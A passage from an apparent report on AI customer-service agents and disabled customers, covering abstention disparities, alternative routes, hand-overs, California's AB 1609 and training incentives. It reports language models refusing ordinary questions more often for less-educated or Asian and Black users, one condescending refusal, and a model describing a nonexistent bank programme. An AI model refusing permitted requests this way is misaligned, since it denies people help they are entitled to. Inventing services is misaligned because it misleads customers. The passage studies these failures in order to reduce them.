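The operator can instead sort calls by what happened in them, such as long pauses, failed lookups or keypad use, and have staff recheck some of each kind. The rechecked calls need to include ones the agent handled confidently. In the worked example, staff who reviewed only the 150 cases handed to them would miss the 40 confident mistakes about the minority. A random tenth of the 850 decisions the agent kept would contain only about five minority cases, so staff should check a larger share of the unusual calls.

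### Correct abstention and slower service

Even if the agent abstains only when it should and staff always reach the right result, one group may still wait longer. In the worked example, the agent refers half of the minority cases to staff but only a ninth of the majority cases. If staff take three days and the agent answers at once, the average wait is a day and a half for the minority and eight hours for the majority.

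Holding every group to the same error limit does not solve this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for this, but acknowledges that groups with high error rates will get fewer answers. With a limit of 10 per cent, the agent in the example could decide all 900 majority cases. Even if it could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it could decide only 44 of the 100 minority cases, 40 correctly and 4 incorrectly. The paper advises operators to monitor how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong.

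*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that withholds a model's uncertain predictions and leaves those applications to a loan officer. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records will go through manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which officer they get. The paper argues that this could be unlawful in Britain as indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, but it would have to explain why a less harmful alternative would not work.

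One alternative they discuss is to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer because everyone goes through the same process, but they doubt it will reliably improve decisions. They cite evidence that most lenders' overrides of a model are no better than chance or favour already advantaged groups. The proposal also assumes that a human decides every case, which is not true of an agent that normally works alone.

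Equalising a model's outputs across groups may not equalise what people do with them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which a model gave participants a set of possible answers, with more answers when it was less certain. Making the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the disparity in participants' decisions, while making them equally large across groups led to less disparity.

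### Unequal refusals by language models

A language model can also abstain by refusing to answer, sometimes for reasons other than not knowing the answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61 per cent without a biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered some of the refused questions correctly for other users.

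GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old models, did not refuse these users more often than they refused users with no biography. The biographies were also partly invented and sometimes stereotyped, so the effect may differ in size for real users.

Later work suggests that refusal depends more on the model than on the kind of person. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models how various people, including a physically disabled person, would judge a text. When asked whether the text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 per cent. But the rate rose from 0.2 per cent for Gemma 7B to 13 per cent for the newer Gemma 2 9B, so an operator cannot assume that a newer model refuses less. These people were characters in the prompt, not the models' users.

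*VISTA* (2026) found a similar split among six models that answered questions about pictures of people. Four of them refused no more than 2.2 per cent of the time for any ethnic group. Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of the time when the picture showed an Asian person and 35 per cent when it showed a Black person, mostly on the grounds that it should not judge by appearance.

Another audit, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found that merely naming an identity group can make a model refuse a harmless request. It did not test requests for accommodations, but customers who make them may have to name a disability to explain what they need. An operator should therefore check that "I'm deaf, can we do this by text?" does not trigger a refusal.

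A refusal can also hurt. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used language models for mental health support said refusals felt especially invalidating when the model had misread their intentions. One had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated the conversation as a request for medical advice. Another wanted the model to ask what a person means before refusing.

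## Offering another route and knowing which rules may bend

An agent often doesn't need to refuse a caller or pass them to staff, because the caller could reach the same result another way. To find that way, the agent has to know the purpose of the step the caller can't complete, what the caller can do instead, and how much of the procedure the agent is allowed to change.

### Finding an alternative route

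The agent should start with the purpose of the step. The bank asks for a passphrase to establish who is calling, which doesn't require speech. An agent that knows this can look for another form of proof instead of just asking for the passphrase again. A language model can often infer a step's purpose, but it may infer the wrong one, so the operator should write the purpose beside each step.

The agent should then ask the person what would work. They usually know, but an open question can be hard to answer. According to *It's Complicated*, people ordinarily speak at over 150 words a minute, while someone using a text-based communication aid may type only two. At that speed an eight-word reply takes four minutes, while choosing between two options may take one key press. Many aids speed up typing by predicting words, but passwords are among the hardest words to predict, which makes a passphrase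 one of the hardest things the bank could ask this customer to type.

The agent should offer concrete options. These can change the channel (a keypad or text chat), the time allowed (a longer pause, or permission to finish tomorrow), the format (one short question at a time) or the evidence the operator accepts (a tenancy letter from someone who has no utility bills).

A limited set of options can also leave out what someone needs. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026), in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, built a tablet interface in which GPT-4o suggested up to eight smart speaker commands at a time as buttons. Some participants couldn't find the exact setting they wanted, and one said that with so few buttons "you're a little bit stuck". They could type instead, but another participant wanted a clearer button for this. The buttons also changed places between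 commands, even after the researchers made the model's output less random. A bank could take its options from a fixed list, always in the same order, and end with "or tell me what would work better".

The agent should confirm a request before any step that matters, for example by asking whether to send a new card to the address on file. The tablet interface confirmed every command, which one participant found tiresome. The agent should also check that the new route works, which it can do by simply asking, "Can you see the chat window?", because an accommodation that does not work in practice does not satisfy the law.

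Finally, the agent can ask whether to use the same route next time. Many of DeVries and colleagues' participants were comfortable with a system that learned their habits, but some wanted to delete parts of their history without wiping all of it. A stored choice should also be easy to change at any time. *It's Complicated* warns against assuming that a person's abilities stay the same. Someone who types easily in the morning may be too tired to type by evening.

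### Options for everyone or only on request

An agent that waits for a request can fit the option to the person and spare other callers a list they don't need. But people who need an alternative every day may have to ask for it every day. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analysed a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 47 per cent of those who used AI captions daily had to request them or set them up at least half the time, compared with 22 per cent of those who used them less often. The figure for hearing users was 27 per cent. The daily group contained only about 29 people, and the survey didn't ask how much of a burden this was, so the result is only suggestive.

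Personalised alternatives can require even more work. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often require disabled people to collect data and tune the system themselves. DeVries and colleagues left out commercial software that learns a person's speech because participants would have had to spend hours training it.

People also can't request an option if they don't know it would help. Several participants in DeVries and colleagues' study were surprised that Amazon's Alexa understood them, and one had always resisted voice devices. This is a reason to tell everyone which options are available, and not to remove the speech option just because a caller is deaf.

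Offering everyone another route is easier on a screen than on the telephone. A "type instead" button takes up a little space and no time, but callers have to listen to each option, and a long spoken menu shuts out people who have trouble remembering it. An operator could show every option on screen but, on a call, mention only one or two after a step has failed. If the caller has agreed to let the bank store a choice, the agent can start with that. People with unusual needs will still have to ask, because no menu can cover every need.

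### How well the alternatives work

DeVries and colleagues asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to control an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, in three ways. They spoke to it directly, spoke to a hidden researcher who repeated their words to the device, and used the touch interface. After doing ten tasks with each method, they rated that method's usability from 0 to 100.

| | Own speech | Researcher repeats speech | Touch |
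|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score | 59.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Standard deviation | 15.9 | 22.6 | 20.8 |
| Typical time to a response | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Participants who found it easiest | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant, but with 20 people the study could easily have missed a real difference. The individual results matter more for an agent. Alexa made no recognition errors for half of the participants but understood nothing that two others said. Some participants loved having a researcher repeat their words, while others disliked the delay and didn't know whether to try again.

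Touch had the highest average score, but more than half of the participants rated it poorly as an alternative to speech. It was slow, and they couldn't use it with their hands full. It may also have done better in the study than it would at home, because the researchers had given GPT-4o examples similar to the test tasks.

Some people find speech easier to use than touch. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed an adult with Down syndrome for nine months. She had given up on a tablet because of its menus and icons, but she used Alexa roughly 600 to 850 times in a typical month. After failed commands, she repeated herself about 20 per cent of the time in the early months and less than 10 per cent by the end. When "stop" gave her trouble, she could stop the music with the Italian word "basta". But the command for notifications often failed because it required a particular word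 that she didn't use in everyday life. One case can't show how common this is, but it is enough to show that switching to touch won't solve every problem with voice.

### When the agent suggests the wrong thing

An agent that relies on general knowledge may suggest an alternative meant for a different disability. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models 234 ordinary questions, then repeated the questions with a disability mentioned. For example, they asked how parents can support children's education at home, first for children in general and then for children with vision impairments. Another model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness.

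Depending on the model, 23 to 57 per cent of answers scored at least 5 per cent lower when the question mentioned a disability. This share was highest for questions about speech impairments, averaging 48 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for vision. The measure does not count answers that improved, and questions about disability may be harder, so it probably exaggerates the bias.

Llama 3.1 8B mistakenly suggested Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. A model recommended captions to people with visual impairments, and another answer described a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. A bank's agent that made the last mistake would send a customer looking for help that isn't available.

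Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible. They checked which of nine kinds of disability each answer covered. GPT-4.1 covered the most, averaging 64 per cent of the categories. It covered vision in 32 of its 35 answers but speech in only 9, and gave detailed advice about speech just once. Instructing four smaller models to consider accessibility added less than half a category per answer.

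This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would fail a customer who mentioned a speech impairment, because a short answer to a broad question has to leave something out. It does suggest that a model is less likely to bring up speech unprompted. Newer models may do better on both tests, but an operator can still prevent the worst mistakes by giving the agent a list of routes that exist and letting it offer only those. The agent's general knowledge can help it decide which route to mention first, but the customer should choose.

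### Mistakes the user cannot check

Some alternatives use AI to turn information into another form, such as a spoken description of a letter or captions for a call. The people who depend on these most are often the least able to check them. In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 21 per cent of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9 per cent of sighted users. Among people who used AI captions, 24 per cent of those who were deaf or hard of hearing said the same, compared with 4 per cent of those without disabilities.

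These figures are shares of people who had ever come to harm, not error rates. Blind and low-vision people also used descriptions much more often (51 per cent at least daily, compared with 9 per cent of sighted users), which probably explains part of the gap. But people can report only the mistakes they notice. When one person asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of ointment, it told them to chew four tablets twice a day. They noticed the mistake because the answer was absurd, but they might have missed a wrong dose that sounded plausible. A panel of 32 experts, whose predictions the American Foundation for the Blind published in 2025, expected picture descriptions to contain hidden mistakes of this kind.

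A description tool should therefore decline to answer when a picture doesn't show enough. sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* describes tests that deliberately included images and videos with too little information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, considers an assistive tool's ability to decline at least as important as its ability to answer.

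An operator can often avoid the conversion. One caption user saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. An agent that has the date in its records can send it as text, so the date doesn't depend on speech recognition. If a blind customer needs a figure from a bank letter, the agent can read it from the account instead of from a photograph.

Privacy also affects whether an alternative is acceptable. If an AI tool neither saved nor shared images, 60 per cent of description users would prefer it to a human reader for sensitive information. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17 per cent of disabled users and 28 per cent of others would. An agent that asks for a photograph of a bank statement should first say who will receive it.

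### Three kinds of rule

How much an agent may change its default procedure depends on the rule that stands in the way. Some rules are only habits. Others protect something that another method could also protect. A few set limits that only a human with authority may waive.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The order of questions, the length of a pause, speech instead of typing | Change it whenever that helps |
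| Replaceable method | A passphrase as proof of identity, a utility bill as proof of address | Use another method that the operator has approved |
| Reserved limit | No new card without proof of identity, no refund to a stranger's account | Keep to it and pass the case to someone with authority |

The operator can sort rules by asking what might go wrong if the agent skipped them. A rule is a habit if skipping it would cause only a little inconvenience. If skipping it could lead to fraud or injury, the operator has to decide whether another method would give the same protection. The agent shouldn't make that decision during a call, because it can't see the bank's fraud records and the caller may be trying to mislead it.

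The same rule can move from one row to another. The shop in the earlier example refunds only the card used to pay, so its agent can't help a customer whose card account has closed. If the shop decides that refunding a bank account in the same name protects it equally well against thieves, the agent can handle the next such refund alone. Some limits come from the law, and neither the agent nor staff can waive those.

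If nobody has classified a rule, the agent can still change it when a mistake would be harmless and easy to undo. Otherwise it should treat the rule as reserved.

### The lost bank card again

The customer with the speech-generating device still has to prove who they are, but they can do it without speaking. The eight-second wait is mostly a habit, so the bank can let its agent wait a minute. This would also give an impostor more time, but they wouldn't get extra guesses if the bank keeps the limit of three attempts.

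More time may not be enough. One person in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey wrote that AI captions were "horrible" at transcribing some speech-generating devices. If the bank's speech recogniser has the same problem, the customer could answer in time and still fail. The agent should therefore offer a method that doesn't depend on speech.

Some of the available methods are safer than others. A code sent to the customer's phone is convenient, but a thief who stole a bag may have both the phone and the card. Approval in the bank's app is safer if the app requires its own PIN. A customer who chose a numeric code earlier can enter it on the keypad. The bank should compare these risks in advance and tell the agent which methods it accepts.

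The agent can also handle freezing the card and replacing it as separate requests. A temporary freeze stops a thief from using the card, and the bank can undo it in seconds, so the agent could apply one on weaker evidence, such as the caller's number and date of birth. Somebody might misuse this to freeze another person's card, but that usually does less harm than leaving a stolen card active. The replacement would still require full proof, but the customer would be safe while they provided it.

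If the caller also wants the new card sent to a different address, the agent should pass the case to staff, because a thief would make the same request. It should also pass the case to staff if no approved method works.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that build models also write guidance on situations like this. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for cases their instructions leave open, but must also stay true to what people intend and accept human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The Spec also lists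 care as a value, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers using past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains the minimum protection mentioned earlier, that no operator can stop the model from telling users what it can't help with.

If the bank's instructions don't mention speech-generating devices, OpenAI's wording supports an agent that offers the keypad. If the bank has explicitly forbidden any route but speech, the agent has no discretion to offer another. Anthropic's minimum would still apply, so before the call ended the customer would at least learn that they needed to try elsewhere. Neither passage lets an agent issue a card without proof of identity.

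Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. Offering a keypad is an easy case. It is harder when the only proof a customer can give is slightly weaker than what the bank has approved, and the bank itself has to decide what the agent should do then.

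### False claims, consistency and authority

A bank may worry that callers will invent a difficulty to get easier treatment. This hardly matters for habits such as how long the agent pauses, because a caller who lies only gets more time to answer. For identity checks, a caller gains nothing by lying if the other method is just as strong. Requiring proof of disability wouldn't make the check safer, because a medical letter doesn't show who is calling.

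More routes can still help an impostor, who will choose the weakest one or try them all. Three guesses at a random four-digit code succeed 3 times in 10,000. Three guesses on each of four routes, each with its own code, succeed about 12 times in 10,000. The bank should count failed attempts across all routes. It should also enforce the identity check in ordinary software, so that the card-ordering tool won't run until the caller passes an approved check. A caller with a persuasive story might then change how the agent talks to them, but they still couldn't get a card without passing the check.

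A bank can let one caller prove their identity by speaking and another by typing and still treat them alike, because both have proved what the bank needs to know. If it gave both callers eight seconds to speak, the one who needs to type would have less chance of getting a card. This answers another objection, that exceptions treat like cases differently.

The objection is stronger against an agent that decides case by case, because it may offer more time to one silent caller and hang up on the next. An operator can reduce this risk by specifying which events trigger which offers, so that everyone who misses a prompt hears the same options. The agent should also record each exception it makes and why, so staff can check whether similar callers got similar help. If staff keep approving the same exception, the operator should write it into the procedure.

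The last objection is that the agent works for the operator, which never asked it to redesign the procedure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a chain of command that models should follow even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. It argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

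This is a good reason for an agent to obey a clear limit, but not to treat every habit as a limit. A bank that set a timer to keep its lines free probably didn't mean to turn away customers who type slowly. But the timer might also be a fraud measure that the bank has kept quiet about. The bank can remove the doubt by telling the agent which rules are habits. If it doesn't, a cautious agent will pass more cases to staff, and customers will wait longer.

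An operator's authority has limits too. A bank can't escape its legal duties to disabled customers by writing their exclusion into a prompt. That doesn't mean the agent should override the prompt by itself. It may misjudge what the law requires, and wrongly skipping an identity check may harm an account holder who isn't on the call. Besides being honest with the caller, the agent can report the barrier to someone who can remove it.

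## Handing the case to a human

If none of the bank's approved methods works for the customer with the speech-generating device, the agent has to pass the case to staff. The earlier calculation assumed that staff would always handle the case correctly, but they can do so only if it reaches someone who is free, knows what has already happened, can communicate with the customer and has the authority to solve the problem.

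### The steps of a hand-over

An agent might hand a case to a human because the customer asks for one, a rule comes up that only staff may waive, attempts keep failing, or the risk of a mistake passes the operator's threshold. A customer's request for a person should be enough by itself. If the agent asks why, a customer who types two words a minute may need several minutes to answer.

The agent should then pause anything that could hurt the person while they wait for a human. The bank's agent would stop its answer timer and keep the case open. A hiring agent would stop the test clock, and a benefits agent would record the date of the claim so that the wait couldn't make it late. The agent should leave protective steps in place, such as the freeze on the lost card.

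Next, the agent writes a note for the person taking over. In the bank example, it might look like this:

| What staff need to know | The agent's note |
|---|---|
| The request | The customer wants to replace a lost debit card |
| What the agent has done | Froze the card at 14:02; has not ordered a new one |
| What the agent tried | Asked for the passphrase three times; the line timed out each time and recorded no wrong answer |
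| What the customer needs | Up to a minute for each reply, or text chat |
| What staff must decide | How this customer can prove their identity |

Without the words "no wrong answer", someone who read "failed security three times" would probably suspect fraud. The note gives no diagnosis, since staff can wait a minute for a reply without knowing why the customer needs the time. The agent should also show the note to the customer or read it aloud, since the customer may want to correct it.

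Someone has to be responsible for the case throughout. A consultant makes this point about hand-overs in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026). A workable rule is that the agent keeps the case until a staff member accepts it, and the staff member keeps it until the customer has a result or a colleague accepts it.

The agent should tell the customer how long the wait is likely to be. The operator should also set a time limit and plan for what happens if nobody answers within it. The agent could then alert a supervisor and either book an appointment or take a message for staff to answer by text. If it only says that everyone is busy and asks the customer to call back, the next call will start with the passphrase again.

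### Where hand-overs break

A loop forms when the staff queue sends the customer back to the agent, perhaps because the office has closed, and the agent restarts the default procedure. The operator can prevent this by storing the state of the case. An agent that finds a case marked "waiting for staff" can put the customer straight back in the queue.

Losing the note is worse for some customers than for others. Repeating a 60-word explanation takes 24 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, but half an hour for someone who types two words a minute.

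Sometimes the customer reaches a person who has to follow the same script as the agent. A customer whose card account has closed, for example, would wait in a queue only to hear again that refunds go to the original card. The operator should therefore send each case to someone who can grant the exception, even if other staff are free sooner. To check whether this works, the operator can measure how many handed-over cases staff resolve, as well as how quickly they pick up.

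A hand-over can also move someone from a channel that suits them to one that doesn't. For example, the agent may give a telephone number to a deaf customer who was using text chat without difficulty.

### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest developed for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions in a text chat and sorts each case so the right specialist team can take it. A second language model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer elsewhere.

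This hand-over model had precision and recall above 90 per cent in all the main situations tested. Precision is the share of its hand-overs that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary hand-overs that it made. If 500 of 10,000 customers needed a human, an agent with 90 per cent recall would miss 50 of them.

Precision can be much lower in use than in a test if fewer people need help, because false alarms then make up a larger share of hand-overs, as they did with the detector of unusual callers. Suppose half of the test conversations needed a hand-over, but only 5 per cent of real ones do. With the same error rates, a model with 90 per cent precision and recall in the test would have only 32 per cent precision in use. Atreya and colleagues don't report the mix in their test, so their figure doesn't show how many needless hand-overs staff would receive.

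The developers tested the hand-overs with a set of trigger phrases, which shows that the model recognises situations they anticipated. They tested how well the agent sorted cases on about 3,000 cases with simulated customers, based on transcripts of old telephone calls. Depending on the language model, the agent was 20.0 to 30.6 per cent more accurate than the bank's old telephone menu. When the bank's own experts tested it, the improvement was 16.0 per cent. Someone who couldn't use the telephone would have left no transcript, so the simulations probably leave out some of the people most likely to need another route.

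The researchers also compared GPT-4.1's yes-or-no ratings of conversations with those of human experts. The two agreed 79 to 92 per cent of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60 per cent on empathy and frustration. Automated ratings would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a hand-over had upset someone.

Two design choices could keep some customers from reaching a human. The paper's example of a hand-over route is a direct telephone line, which a deaf customer may be unable to use. The agent also blocks messages that aren't in English. If that filter runs before the hand-over model, a customer who asks in Polish to speak to a person will not reach one.

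### A system that counts before handing over

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a customer-service system in use at a financial platform. At each turn, a language model can propose an answer, a clarifying question or a hand-over. Ordinary software tracks how many clarifying questions the system has asked and whether the customer has requested a human, and it decides whether a hand-over goes ahead.

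This prevents the model from asking questions forever. But a single request for a person may not be enough to trigger a handoff, because the system uses the state of the conversation as well as the latest message. It resets that state when the subject changes. If an operator treated each security check as a new subject, a caller could fail several of them without reaching the limit, so the operator would need to count failures separately across the whole conversation.

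After a hand-over, staff see the customer's question, the relevant conversation, the agent's attempted reply and the evidence behind it, including up to 50 help articles. They can mark the article that would have answered the question, or report that none exists. Developers use this feedback to improve the search or fill gaps in the help articles. This is a good way to learn about people the procedure doesn't fit, provided those people reach staff. Wu and colleagues don't list the customer's communication needs among the information staff see, so an operator would have to add them.

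After launch, reviewers checked 1,508 conversations from the new system and 1,508 from the one it was replacing. They judged 89.52 per cent of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.00 per cent of the old one's. The customers came through different entry points and weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the customers themselves. The result is encouraging for the service as a whole, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure hand-over accuracy separately, so it doesn't show whether the right people reached a human.

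### Many agents sharing one human

Staff can give a case proper attention only if other cases don't take up all their time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, published in October 2026, models several agents that share one human. Each agent lacks one fact it needs to finish its task. In each period, it can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or ask the human. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep working or searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

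Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success, the second 21 per cent and the third 14 per cent. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the human is unavailable as long as:

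q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the human's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the probability that the human is available in a given period. A successful search saves the human's time and an average wait of 1/a periods.

In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking the human sooner. Suppose there is a penalty of 1 for a question, an answer or a period of delay, and 0.1 for a search, and the human is available half the time. There is a 50 per cent chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, one search will find it.

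| | Average cost of searching first | Average cost of asking first | Chance of needing the human under the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 50% |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 75% |

If the agent has no other work, it searches first and asks the human only if the search fails. If it has other work, it asks immediately, because it can do that work while the human answers, whereas searching would delay it. Half the time, the human is available and answers in the first period. Otherwise the agent searches. In a quarter of all cases, the human is unavailable in the first period and the search fails, so the agent still needs the human.

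An operator shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks a human for help. But a question that is sensible for one agent may delay another that can only get its answer from the human. In one example from the paper, a search has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer for an urgent task and a 10 per cent chance for a less urgent one. If only these two tasks are waiting, the human should answer the urgent one first. If a third task arrives that only the human can resolve, the human should start with the less urgent of the original two while the urgent task's agent searches. That search will probably succeed, leaving the human free for the third task.

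A bank customer who needs an exception is like that third task. The paper proposes a scheduling policy that penalises each question for the delay it causes others. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average penalty was within 0.07 per cent of the optimum and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask.

The model assumes that the human always answers correctly and that the operator has good estimates of the costs and probabilities. If a bank gave every lost card the same cost of delay, it would have no reason to help a customer without a second account first. The paper also mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. Making it harder to reach a human may shorten the queue, but it would also keep out some customers who need one.

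### California's AB 1609

California's AB 1609 limits how long large businesses can keep customers from reaching a human. The governor approved it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs considerably from earlier drafts.

The law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. It exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, credit reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It doesn't cover free services, public agencies or job applicants, so it won't help someone stuck with a benefits agent or a hiring agent.

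During regular business hours, a customer must be able to request a human on every platform the business uses for customer service. Commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests are enough. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a human within 15 minutes; or
- give them a specific appointment within one business day.

It must also try not to put the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time after a human answers, or for more than an hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also prohibits a business from presenting a chatbot as human.

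Only public prosecutors can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, so the deterrent may depend on whether courts count each delayed customer as a separate violation. A business can show good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, and it isn't liable for failures caused by emergencies or unforeseen circumstances beyond its control.

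The final law has no provision on accessible channels. The April version would have let a customer who asked for a human choose between text, email and telephone, and would have required an estimate of the wait, but legislators had removed both provisions by the end of June (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The final text doesn't require a business to offer any channel it wasn't already offering on 1 January 2027. It also doesn't require the human to have authority to solve the problem, or the agent to pass on what it has learned.

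A bank could therefore comply with AB 1609 by connecting a deaf customer to a telephone adviser within 15 minutes, but it might still be breaking disability law, because AB 1609 doesn't remove duties under other laws.

### The arguments over cost and access

A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer-service staff, sponsored the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the union argued that automated systems trap people in scripted loops and sometimes disconnect them without help, which can put their health or employment at risk. The union also wanted to protect its members' jobs, but that doesn't make its complaints about loops untrue.

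The committee cites a 2024 survey by the research company Ipsos in which 35 per cent of people said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85 per cent said they usually needed a human. The share who need a human may have changed since then as chatbots have improved.

Business groups objected mainly to the cost. In a June 2026 letter, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, joined its allies in saying the bill would raise prices and might make service worse. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the industry group Internet Works argued that time limits push staff to value speed over solving the problem, and that secure online tools are often safer than a telephone call for checking identity. The point about identity checks is a fair objection to making everyone use the telephone, but it also supports letting customers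 choose the channel, a choice the legislature had removed.

Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times in a March draft too rigid. The draft allowed only five minutes to connect a customer to a person. A fixed limit is hard to meet because demand varies. Suppose ten staff can each handle six calls an hour. If 90 calls arrive in an hour, 30 callers will be waiting at the end of it, and the last will wait about another 30 minutes. Keeping up would take 15 staff, a third of whom would have nothing to do in a normal hour of 60 calls.

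The final law answers much of this objection by allowing 15 minutes or an appointment and requiring only a good-faith effort. An appointment suits some people better than a queue, such as a customer who needs time to prepare a reply on a speech-generating device. It is less useful to someone whose money is leaving their account now. The law sets the same limits for both customers, so the business still has to decide who can't wait.

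### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed its own rule. According to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026), businesses would have to disclose that a customer-service system is automated and let customers speak to a person instead. The automated system would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group, says in *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) that the city drew on research the group had done with a centre at Columbia Law School.

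New York City's proposed rules for automated customer service cover telephone menus as well as AI chatbots. Failing to tell consumers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

There is no equivalent federal law. A 2025 proposal by two US senators would have required call centres to tell customers whether an agent was AI and transfer them to a US-based centre on request, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

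New York's proposal could help some people whom California's law misses. Under AB 1609, the time limits start when the customer asks for a human. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) reports that New York would require businesses to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot can't fulfil their request. If the final rule keeps that trigger, a business might have to connect a caller to a human when the agent can't understand their speech, even if it fails to recognise that they are asking for one.

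## Training agents to ask, adapt and hand over

A text channel or a staff queue helps only if the agent recognises that it should stop following the default procedure. Developers can include instructions on when to stop, but training also affects whether the agent does. Training that rewards finished tasks can make an agent more likely to force people through the standard procedure, even if nobody intended that.

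### Why guessing pays

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on how its attempts are scored.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer, "I don't know" and a request for clarification all earn nothing. Even a model that is only 10 per cent sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing (0.1 points) than by abstaining (none). Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give some, but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts. Developers want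 their models to do well on these tests, so they have a reason to train them to guess.

The same arithmetic applies to a bank's agent. The table compares three invented ways of scoring it. The first two columns show the agent's average score for finishing a task when it has a 10 or an 80 per cent chance of being right.

| Scoring | Finish at 10% | Finish at 80% | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct result | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
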